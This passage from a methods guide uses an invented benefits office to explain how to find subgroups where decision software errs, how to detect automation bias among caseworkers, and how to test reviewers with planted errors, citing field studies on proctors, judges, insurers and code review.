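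An organisation can't easily do this itself, because the researchers trained up to 4,200 models for a single dataset. The method also returns a list of cases without an explanation. When the team asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, the models' suggestions for the sketches included "extreme weather conditions". As a practical substitute, the benefits office could compare the candidate models' error rates in every group it knows, including any it has discovered.

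### Error trees for recorded data

The methods so far suit images and other data that don't come in columns. Much of a decision record is a table, where a group can be defined by a simple condition, such as "region = north and savings under €500". Salaudeen and colleagues name Slice Finder, SSD++ and DivExplorer as tools that search for such groups. An ordinary decision tree can also find them if it is trained to predict the software's errors instead of the claims' outcomes.

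Suppose the benefits office had never asked claimants whether they were employed or self-employed, so nobody could produce the cohort table that revealed the 24% error rate. The office still records which types of file each claimant uploads. Its random samples from months 4 and 5, when the component versions were the same, together contain 1,200 claims with expert labels. The recommendation was wrong on 60 of them.

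Each claim becomes a row with its recorded fields, such as region, age band, file types and upload method, and a final column that is 1 if the recommendation was wrong and 0 if it was right. The algorithm tries splitting the claims in two on every field and picks the split that best separates correct recommendations from wrong ones. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) for a group with error rate *p*. It is zero if the recommendations in a group are all right or all wrong. For the whole sample, it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0950.

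| Possible split | Wrong if yes | Wrong if no | Average impurity after the split | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files include an invoice | 15 of 54 (28%) | 45 of 1,146 (4%) | 0.0901 | 0.0049 |
| Files are photographs | 30 of 480 (6%) | 30 of 720 (4%) | 0.0948 | 0.0002 |

The average weights each side by its number of claims. Invoices reduce the impurity over 20 times as much as photographs, so the algorithm splits on invoices first. It then repeats the search on each side. The office limits the tree to three levels and at least 20 claims per group, and gets this result:

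| Group | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and payment reminders | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Invoices without reminders | 34 | 4 | 12% |
| No invoices, northern district, savings under €500 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All other claims | 1,121 | 40 | 4% |

The tree found the group "income proved by invoices" without any field for employment status. In this example, 450 of the 10,000 claims in month 4 included invoices, and the software's recommendations were wrong for 126 of them (28%). Self-employed people made 400 of these claims, and employees with side jobs made the other 50. Another 100 self-employed people proved their income in different ways, and the software got only 8 of their claims wrong. The tree's rule therefore describes the failure better than employment status would. The split on payment reminders also suggests that the errors occur because the new document reader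 counts the same sum twice.

Many programs prune a tree by removing splits that don't improve its predictions. Errors are so rare here that nearly every group contains more right recommendations than wrong ones. The tree would therefore predict "right" almost everywhere, and pruning could remove most of the useful splits. The office should turn pruning off and read the error rate in each group.

Trees also choose one split at a time, so they can miss groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as age and form type in the earlier example. Because neither attribute separates the errors by itself, a tree may never split on either. Searching over pairs of attributes would find this group but would also produce more false leads.

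A tree can only use the fields in its table. To look for dim photographs, which the table doesn't record, the office could embed the images, cluster them, and add each claim's cluster number as another field. The tree could then combine that field with the others.

### Why a discovered group may not be real

Any search over many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If every claim has a 5% chance of a wrong recommendation, a group of 20 claims will contain four or more errors about 1.6% of the time. Among 200 such groups, about three would have an error rate of at least 20%.

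The office can measure this risk by shuffling the error column, so that the 60 errors fall on random claims, and fitting the tree again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the best split tends to be by chance alone. If the real split on invoices is larger than all but a few of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because each shuffle repeats the whole search, the test also accounts for the fields that the algorithm tried and rejected.

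Error rates for discovered groups also tend to be overestimated, because the search picked the groups for their errors. A similar effect appears when developers repair a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of correcting models that rely on misleading features. Results were consistently better on the validation data, which the researchers had used to choose among versions of each model, than on the final test data. With only two examples of a minority group, an extensive search over settings could pick a model that got both right by luck.

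A group can also be real but be described wrongly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from discovered groups. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly.

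The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description, including ones that the student hadn't seen. They found enough for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. By this test, 73% of the descriptions from Domino's groups were correct, 49% of those from PlaneSpot's and 35% of those from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

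The students found the tools' groups easier to describe than the random ones, but a description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group fitted the description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the tools' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. A tool may collect the few snowy photographs on which the model failed and leave out the many on which it succeeded, so the model appears to have a problem with snow. The three students who saw each group also often interpreted it differently. All three agreed on what it showed for only 25% of the groups, and all three disagreed for 30%.

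The study was small, and its participants were students looking at everyday objects. Caseworkers who know the documents might do better, but they might also be quicker to read a familiar explanation into a group that has none.

Every method here depends on its labels. If the office used caseworkers' overrides in place of expert labels, it would mostly find the groups that caseworkers check carefully. For example, if caseworkers corrected only one in seven of the wrong recommendations on invoice claims, they would override 4% of all recommendations on those claims. That is close to the rate for other claims, so the tree would be unlikely to split on invoices. The experts may also disagree more about some groups than others, so the office should compare their agreement inside and outside a discovered group.

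### Confirming a group on new claims

To confirm a group, the office should treat it as a guess and test it on claims that played no part in the search. Johnson and colleagues took their test photographs from the same collection that the tools had searched. Claims that arrive later are a stricter test, as long as no component has changed. For the invented office, the steps could be:

1. Write each candidate group as a rule that anyone can apply without knowing which recommendations were wrong, such as "the files include at least one invoice". For a group of images, have two people write descriptions separately, and drop the group if they can't agree.
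2. Decide before looking at new labels how many groups to test and what result counts. The office tests two, the invoice claims and the claims from the northern district, and will treat a group as confirmed if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 10%, twice the overall error rate.
3. Draw 100 random claims from month 6 that fit each rule. Take them from all the claims that fit, including those that look easy.
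4. Mix them with the regular monthly sample and have experts decide them blind, without telling them which groups are under suspicion.
5. Compare each group's error rate with the rate for the other claims.

The extra 200 claims take two experts about 133 hours in total. Because there are two groups to test, each gets a 97.5% interval instead of a 95% one, which keeps the chance of falsely confirming either one low.

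| Group | Wrong in the search | Wrong in month 6 | 97.5% interval | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 15 of 54 (28%) | 27 of 100 (27%) | 18% to 38% | yes |
| No invoices, northern district, savings under €500 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2% to 12% | no |

The office should then check whether something associated with invoices, rather than the invoices themselves, explains the errors. For example, if most people photograph their invoices, the photographs might be the problem. Suppose 60 of the 100 invoice claims had photographs, with 16 errors (27%), and 40 had digital files, with 11 errors (28%). The error rates are nearly the same, so the failure doesn't depend on whether the invoice was photographed.

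*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* looked for subgroup failures in software that classifies suspicious areas on mammograms. After adjusting for overlaps between groups, the study found no significant link between race or breast density and missed abnormalities. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the tissue pattern, still raised the risk of a miss.

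Once the office has confirmed the invoice group, it can add the rule to its monthly cohort table and apply it to earlier claims, because the decision records list the files. It should also keep a note of the northern group. The interval for that group's error rate reaches 12%, so the rate could still be twice the normal one. If the same group turned up in another search, a larger sample would be worth taking.

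## Reading handling times and approval rates for signs of automation bias

The new document reader probably caused most of the errors on invoice claims, but caseworkers reviewed all of those claims and could have corrected the errors. The decision records give some idea of how careful the reviews were. At the invented benefits office, the median handling time fell from 12 minutes in month 1 to 7 minutes in month 4, while the approval rate rose from 95.5% to 97.0%.

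The main warning sign of automation bias is that reviewers decide faster and agree with the system more often, because a reviewer who stops weighing the evidence saves time and finds fewer errors. The office should calculate both figures on the same claims. Batch approvals have blank handling times, so they count towards the approval rate but not the median handling time. If they become more common, the approval rate can rise without any change in the recorded times.

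### Innocent explanations and how to check them

Both figures can move this way without anyone becoming careless. Each innocent explanation predicts something else that the office can look for.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Result at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | Experts find fewer wrong recommendations | The error rate is still about 5% |
| Easier cases | Times and approval rates stay the same within each type of claim | Times fell for every type |
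| Practice | New staff speed up most, and caseworkers correct as many errors as before | Long-serving staff also sped up, and corrections fell |

Better software alone is unlikely to explain the 97.0% approval rate. A more accurate upgrade would have left caseworkers less to correct, so they could reasonably have worked faster. But if they still caught 90% of errors, a 97.0% approval rate would require an error rate of 3.3%. In the blind re-decisions from months 4 and 5, experts found 60 wrong recommendations among 1,200 claims, which puts the error rate between about 3.8% and 6.2%. One month's sample of 600 would not quite have ruled out 3.3%, because its range would have been 3.3% to 6.7%.

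Software development offers an example of easier cases. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the program. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports that pull requests from AI agents were merged faster on average than those from people.

The study, published in 2026, suggests that Codex, the agent whose changes were accepted fastest, may get simpler and better-defined tasks. Changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human-written changes, so quick acceptance didn't mean reviewers had ignored them. At the benefits office, the number of self-employed claims was the same in both months, and handling times fell for both self-employed and other claims, so an easier mix of claims can't explain the drop.

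Reviewers may also save time on purpose where the risk is low. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of AI-written changes to tests, 41% of those that reorganise existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. The paper interprets this as triage by perceived risk. Sensible triage at the benefits office would reduce the time spent on simple payslip claims and preserve it for complicated ones, but handling times there fell most for self-employed people.

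Average handling times and approval rates can change because different caseworkers handled the cases, even if no one changed how they work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, probably because a few prolific people accounted for much of it. The benefits office should therefore repeat its comparison using only caseworkers who worked in both months.

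Practice usually speeds up new staff the most, and the gains then level off. Suppose 30 of the office's 40 caseworkers have done the job for more than two years, and their median time fell from 11 minutes to 7. Experience with claims is unlikely to explain that drop, although a new screen might have saved everybody some clicks. The number of corrections is a better check, because someone who has become quicker through skill should correct at least as many errors as before. At the office, overrides fell by a third while the error rate stayed at 5%. Practice and bias can also occur together, since months of mostly sound recommendations can make people both quicker and less watchful.

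### A lower bound on missed errors

The office can calculate the smallest number of errors that caseworkers must have let through. Let *e* be the share of all cases with a wrong recommendation, *o* the share that reviewers override, and *c* the share where an override corrects an error. The share of all cases that are errors let through is then *e* − *c*. Every correction is an override, so *c* can't be larger than *o*, and therefore

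errors let through ≥ *e* − *o*

In month 4, the lower bound was 5% − 3% = 2% of 10,000 claims, so at least 200 wrong recommendations were accepted. In month 1, it was 5% − 4.5% = 0.5%, or at least 50. The highest possible catch rate, *o*/*e*, fell from 90% in month 1 to 60% in month 4.

The true figures equal these bounds only because every override at the office was a correction. If 60 of the 300 overrides in month 4 had replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, the override rate would still be 3%, but caseworkers would have corrected 240 errors, let 260 through and added 60 of their own.

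If overrides outnumber errors, the bound is negative and gives no information about missed errors, but some of the overrides must have been mistakes. With 500 wrong recommendations and 700 overrides, reviewers must have overridden at least 200 correct recommendations, so a high override rate isn't proof of good review.

The error rate has to come from outside the review process. If final decisions are used as labels, the error rate equals the override rate, so the bound is zero every month. A vendor's figure can also be misleading. If the vendor measured a 2% error rate on tidy test documents, the bound would be negative in month 4 and the manager might see no problem.

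Uncertainty in the error rate carries over to the bound. With one month's sample of 600 claims, the bound for month 4 could be from 30 to 370 missed errors. Combining the samples from months 4 and 5 narrows the range to between 80 and 320. If the office can match each expert label to the final decision on the same claim, counting the accepted errors directly works better. It would find about 12 in a sample of 600, for an estimate of 200 a month and a range of about 90 to 310.

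The bound is more useful when nobody can match labels to decisions, for example when auditors have removed the claim numbers. It also lets the office track missed errors each week from the override count, as long as the error rate stays about the same. The office can also apply it to a single cohort. Recommendations for self-employed people were wrong 24% of the time in month 4, so any override rate below 24% on their claims means missed errors.

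### Time, difficulty and the software's confidence

The records contain other signs of how carefully caseworkers review claims. The figures below are invented. Scores within 0.20 of the 0.60 threshold count as uncertain.

| Signal | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, self-employed claims | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Median time, other claims | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Overrides where the software is unsure (1,500 claims) | 270 (18%) | 120 (8%) |
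| Overrides on all other claims (8,500) | 180 (2.1%) | 180 (2.1%) |
| Self-employed claims where the caseworker opened an income document | 460 of 500 (92%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Approval rate before noon | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Approval rate after noon | 95.4% | 97.8% |

People who weigh evidence take longer when there is more to weigh. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams took an average of 12.15 minutes per report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. The few reports that took less than five minutes were unambiguous.

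Self-employed claims at the benefits office took two and a half times as long as other claims in month 1 but only about 1.3 times as long in month 4. This narrowing is more worrying than the fall in the overall median handling time. The office should measure difficulty from the claim itself, such as by the number of files or how often experts disagree about similar claims, because using handling time to define difficulty would make the comparison circular.

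Effort can also shift away from difficult cases for reasons other than automation bias. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) ran an experiment with 86 caseworkers at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. For a random half of their clients, the caseworkers saw predictions of how long they would be unemployed. The offices wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with people whose predicted unemployment was short.

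Arni and Körtner attribute the shift in effort to fear of blame. If a client with a favourable prediction stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor can no longer attribute this to a difficult case. The experiment measured the shift but not the motive, so the explanation rests on their model. An office that sees less time going to difficult claims should still ask what its managers reward.

Comparing override rates by the software's confidence gives another clue. Suppose the experts' samples show an error rate of 20% where the software is unsure and 2.4% elsewhere, in both months. Careful caseworkers would override far more often where the software is unsure, even if they never see the score, because most of the errors are there. In month 1, the caseworkers' override rate was nearly nine times as high there as elsewhere, but by month 4 it was less than four times as high.

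Applying the bound to each group shows where the missed errors are. In month 4, caseworkers approved at least 180 of the 300 wrong recommendations where the software was unsure, and at least 20 of the 200 elsewhere. They apparently still noticed obvious mistakes but had stopped working through the close calls. This signal is useful only if the score predicts errors. If errors were equally common at every score, an even override rate would be reasonable.

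### Evidence left unopened

In month 4, caseworkers decided 58% of self-employed claims without opening any proof of income, and on those claims they probably relied on the document reader's figure. If the drop in how often they open these documents began in the week of a screen redesign, the redesign is the likely cause and reversing it might solve the problem. A gradual decline over several months would fit growing trust in the software better.

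The office could also compare the override rate on claims where caseworkers opened the files with the rate on claims where they didn't. The difference would overstate the benefit of opening the files, because caseworkers tend to open them when something already looks wrong.

Judges, too, can misreport what they considered. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and automated risk assessment, cites a study of bail decisions in which judges said they weighed many factors, including charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. People can therefore follow a recommendation without much further thought even when it comes from another person rather than software.

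In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported extremely short review times at Cigna, a large US health insurer. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. According to internal documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average.

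Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them.

An average of 1.2 seconds leaves no time to weigh evidence, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals couldn't show that either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. ProPublica later reported that a member of Congress had noted in a letter to Cigna that about 80% of one set of appealed denials ended in the patient's favour, but those were denials of prior authorisation, which is a different process. The dispute is still in court. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that plan members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

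PxDx isn't a clear example of automation bias, because the former employees describe a process that never involved reading the files. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared these cases. Looking only for trends can miss this kind of problem, because an office whose reviewers approved everything from the first day would have steady handling times and approval rates. The office also needs to check whether its starting levels were plausible.

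### Fixed minimum times

The field evidence gives little support for setting a minimum handling time, such as five minutes per claim. The quickest decisions in Douglas County took one minute, and they were quick because the reports were clear. A five-minute rule would flag those decisions and pass a caseworker who spent six minutes on the wrong document. Caseworkers could also game the rule easily.

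A much lower limit is easier to defend. If loading and reading the shortest payslip takes a practised caseworker at least 20 seconds, a claim decided in 5 seconds can't have had a proper check. The office can use a limit like this to choose claims for blind re-decision.

Any stricter rule should be based on the office's own labelled claims. For claims of the same type, the office could compare the share of errors caseworkers let through when they decided in under three minutes with the share when they took longer. If the shares are similar, there is no case for a three-minute minimum. A monthly sample contains only about 12 accepted errors, so the office would need many months of labels, or an extra sample of fast decisions, to see a difference.

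### Differences between reviewers

If the office assigns claims at random, caseworkers should get similar mixes and have similar override rates, but chance still produces large differences. With 40 caseworkers, each reviews about 250 claims a month and, at a 3% override rate, makes about 7.5 overrides. A caseworker who is as careful as the others will make two or fewer in about 2% of months, so the office should expect nearly one such result among its 40 staff every month. A month with no overrides would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 caseworker-months, so it is worth discussing with the caseworker.

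A caseworker who often overrides the system may make better or worse decisions than the rest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will commit an offence or miss a court date.

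The office should also compare override rates across groups of claimants. Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges' departures from a sentencing algorithm's advice were related to the defendant's age, employment, marital status and race. The race-related departures meant longer sentences for Black defendants.

### Queues and time of day

In month 4, caseworkers overrode 190 recommendations on the 5,000 claims they decided before noon and 110 on the 5,000 they decided afterwards. If the time of day made no difference, each half would have about 150, and chance would rarely move either figure by more than 17. In month 1, the halves were almost equal. The gap could mean that caseworkers tire during the day, but they may also do the difficult claims first. Comparing claims of the same type, or having the system randomize the order, would help separate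 the two explanations.

Queue length needs the same care, because a holiday or a change in the law may both lengthen the queue and bring in unusual claims. The office can compare each caseworker's decisions on the same type of claim on busy and quiet days.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of code review among 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and AI had written about 90% of them. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

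The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the benefits office's queue grew in the same way, each caseworker might carefully review the same number of claims but a smaller share of the total.

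The usual quality measures changed little. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. point out that the merge rate means little once review has become more lenient, and approval rates have the same problem. Reversals are better evidence, but many defects never lead to one, and rapid growth in new code can lower their share. Automated review also grew from 19% of pull requests to 84% and may have caught some of what people missed. The study found no sudden drop in quality, but it had no independent count of errors, so nobody can calculate the bound for this company.

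### Reviewers who corrected the software

Other field studies found reviewers who didn't simply follow the software. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20 for most reports. The highest-risk reports also carried a flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged report uninvestigated. A fault in the system then made some scores wrong.

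*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have given. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% in the second. The workers seem to have used what they heard on the call or read in the county's records to spot reports that the software had underrated.

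The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later analysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), found only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the difference could easily be chance. It also found signs that wrong flags may have led to unnecessary investigations, although the sample was too small to be sure. That would fit the earlier evidence that people correct software less often when a correction takes extra effort.

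The fault didn't affect reports at random, so the underrated families may have differed from the others in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers did well partly because they could still see the original records and had time to read them. Many had also learned the job before the software arrived. The benefits office could check whether that experience matters by comparing caseworkers who started before it introduced its system with those who started after.

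In Douglas County, the teams discussed each report before looking at its risk score. Eiermann and colleagues examined 207 reports, some of them handled by teams with access to the scores, and found only two decisions that changed because of a score. Teams dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, and they usually blamed the tool when a score contradicted their view, but the researchers saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team's decision. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful.

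Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges seem to have relied less on risk scores over time. They also describe a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, in which judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges without them. They conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias, though they want more long-term studies.

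That conclusion may not carry over to the benefits office. Most of the research covers a few tools used in US courts, which are not very accurate. In one systematic review of six pretrial tools, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A judge using such a tool will regularly see it fail. A caseworker whose software is right 95% of the time sees only one wrong recommendation in 20 claims, and may not recognise it as wrong.

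## Testing reviewers with planted errors, group by group

Handling times and approval rates are only indirect evidence of how many errors reviewers miss. Planted errors measure this directly. The office puts a case with a deliberately wrong recommendation in the queue and checks whether the reviewer corrects it. Because the office knows the right answer in advance, it doesn't have to wait for an appeal or for experts to find a mistake. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher from an experiment on teachers says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

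### How to plant errors

The invented benefits office could follow these steps each month:

1. Choose past claims that experts have already decided blind and whose claimants have their final decision. Copy them, and change the names, addresses and claim numbers. An error planted in a live claim could cost a real person money if a safeguard failed.
2. Put the error where real ones occur. For example, add a payment reminder to an invoice in the document reader's output, then run the scoring model and the rules on the doubled income. The caseworker sees "refuse" next to an income of €2,300, as in a real mistake. "Refuse" next to the correct income of €1,150 would look odd and be too easy to catch.
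3. Plant both wrong refusals and wrong grants.
4. Give the same files, without any recommendation, to a few caseworkers who won't see the plants. If only 85% of them decide correctly, the office can't expect reviewers to catch all the plants.
5. Add an equal number of copied claims with right recommendations. Otherwise caseworkers could learn that any claim that looks copied must be wrong.
6. Mix the copies into the ordinary queue at random times, and send each one to a caseworker who didn't handle the original.
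7. Have the system check every decision against a confidential list of copies before it sends a letter or a payment, and cancel the decision if the claim is on the list. Test this block with a few dummy claims first. Calls and letters to the invented claimant should go to the monitoring team.
8. Count a plant as caught if the final decision is right. Decide beforehand how to count a caseworker who asks the claimant about the suspicious figure but hasn't yet decided.

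The office then leaves the copies out of all its other statistics and out of any data that will train the next model.

### Sixty plants a month

The invented office plants 60 errors in month 1 and another 60 in month 4. It puts 14 of each 60 in self-employed claims, because a sample proportionate to that group's 5% share of the queue would contain only three.

| | Plants each month | Caught in month 1 | Caught in month 4 |
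|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 14 | 11 (79%) | 3 (21%) |
| All others | 46 | 37 (80%) | 30 (65%) |
| Total | 60 | 48 (80%) | 33 (55%) |

The overall catch rate fell by 25 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or about 8 points, so the true fall is probably between 9 and 41 points. Sixty planted errors a month are just enough to detect a fall of this size four times out of five. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% as reliably, the office would need about 290 a month.

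The group results are less precise. For self-employed claims in month 4, the 95% interval for the share of errors caught runs from 8% to 48%. A blind re-decision of 185 self-employed claims would give a narrower interval, 13% to 37%, because it would contain about 44 real errors, of which caseworkers had caught about 10. Planted errors are more useful for groups in which the software rarely fails. If it got 1% of a group's 500 monthly claims wrong, the group would contain only five real errors a month.

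The planted errors can also be used to correct the earlier catch rates of 90% in month 1 and 60% in month 4, which counted every override as a correction. If caseworkers caught real errors at the same rate as planted ones, they corrected 400 of the 500 wrong recommendations in month 1 and 275 in month 4. They made 450 overrides in month 1 and 300 in month 4, so the other 50 and 25 overrides must have replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

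### What can spoil the test

People may miss more errors when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planting errors makes them more common, though at the benefits office the plants raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 5.0% to about 5.5%. But if the software were wrong in just 0.5% of claims, 60 plants would more than double the share, and the office would be testing its caseworkers under easier conditions than they normally face. It would then do better to plant fewer errors each month and combine the results from several months.

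Plants can also become recognisable. Caseworkers may notice that the test claims always involve doubled invoices, arrive on a Monday or come from people who never phone, and so catch the plants without getting better at catching real errors. The office can check for this by asking some caseworkers from another team to pick out the plants from a mixture of plants and real errors. If they do better than chance, the office needs new plants. It should also compare the catch rate on plants with the rate on the real errors in its blind sample. A much higher rate on plants would suggest that they are too easy or that people recognise them.

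Staff should agree to the practice before it starts, because secret tests could damage their trust when they find out. The office can tell them that some claims are tests without saying which or when, and promise to report results only for whole teams and types of claim. Individual scores would mean little, since 60 test claims spread among 40 caseworkers come to one or two each.

Telling staff about the planted errors may make them more alert. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the warned group corrected more errors. To keep months comparable, the office should tell staff well before it plants the first errors and avoid new announcements between the months it compares.

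### Fake cheating alerts at the Duolingo English Test

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, describe planted errors in a running system, the Duolingo English Test, which people take remotely. A model analyses test takers' typing rhythm to detect copying from another source and wrongly flags an estimated 1% of those who aren't copying. After the exam, a proctor watches the recording and accepts the alert only if there is other evidence of cheating.

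The researchers, who work for Duolingo, ran two studies, each with 170 sessions chosen at random from those in which the model had raised no copying alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They attached a fake copying alert to each session and mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision couldn't harm them.

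The first study ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025. Duolingo's guidelines then listed "irregular typing patterns" as a suspicious behaviour, which let proctors confirm an alert with much the same evidence that had triggered it. On 28 March, Duolingo removed that item from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to accept an alert if they saw nothing suspicious. The second study ran from 15 to 31 July with different sessions.

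| Share of alerts that proctors rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake alerts, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors accepted 82% of the fake alerts about Chinese test takers but only 32% of those about Western (American, Canadian or French) test takers. The overall rate of 50% does not show this gap. Under the new guidelines, the gap shrank from 50 points to 16, while the gap between Western and Indian test takers stayed about the same, at 28 points before and 29 after.

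The group figures are rough because each covers only 15 to 30 test takers. Of the three increases, only the one for Chinese test takers was statistically significant. The Western increase had a p-value of .104, above the usual limit of .05, although the paper's discussion describes it as significant. Belzak and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from a mismatch between proctors and test takers, since about 70% of the proctors were based in the Americas or Europe and only 13% in Asia. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

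The new guidelines may not account for all of the change, since the studies were five months apart and the test's design had changed. The increase in rejected genuine alerts could mean that proctors dismissed more of the model's false alarms or that they let more cheats through.

The fake alerts were probably easier to reject than real false alarms. Belzak and colleagues attached them to ordinary sessions and excluded sessions that had needed a second review, whereas a real false alarm would involve someone whose typing looks like copying. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it put every planted error in a simple payslip claim.

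### Teachers, caseworkers, pathologists and cadets

Other researchers have shown people wrong advice in experiments outside their daily work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers saw which of the student's five answers were right and then gave their own mark. The mark of 5 was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2.

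When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between teachers and regions, the remaining error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

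The original mark was three points off, and teachers who saw the harsh one removed only about half of the error on average, whatever the label said. Much of this under-correction therefore has nothing to do with AI. People seem to stay close to a mark that someone else has already given. The effect of the AI label in the harsh version is a good reason to plant errors in both directions. Wrong refusals are the benefits office's equivalent of harsh marks, so a test that used only wrong grants might miss the problem.

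The experiment closest to the benefits office is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). Its participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people with food stamps, a US benefit for buying groceries. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions between 53% and 100%.

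The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on the easy questions, accuracy was 75% without a suggestion and about 30% with a wrong one. On the hard questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy only from 22% to 13%, because most people would have got those wrong anyway. Only four of the questions with wrong suggestions were easy, so the 30% is approximate, but the difference is large.

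The caseworkers also had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation. They followed its suggestions about equally often whether it was good or bad. This seems to conflict with the review's finding that people miss more errors with consistently accurate automation, but 45 questions may be too few for people to learn how far they can trust a tool.

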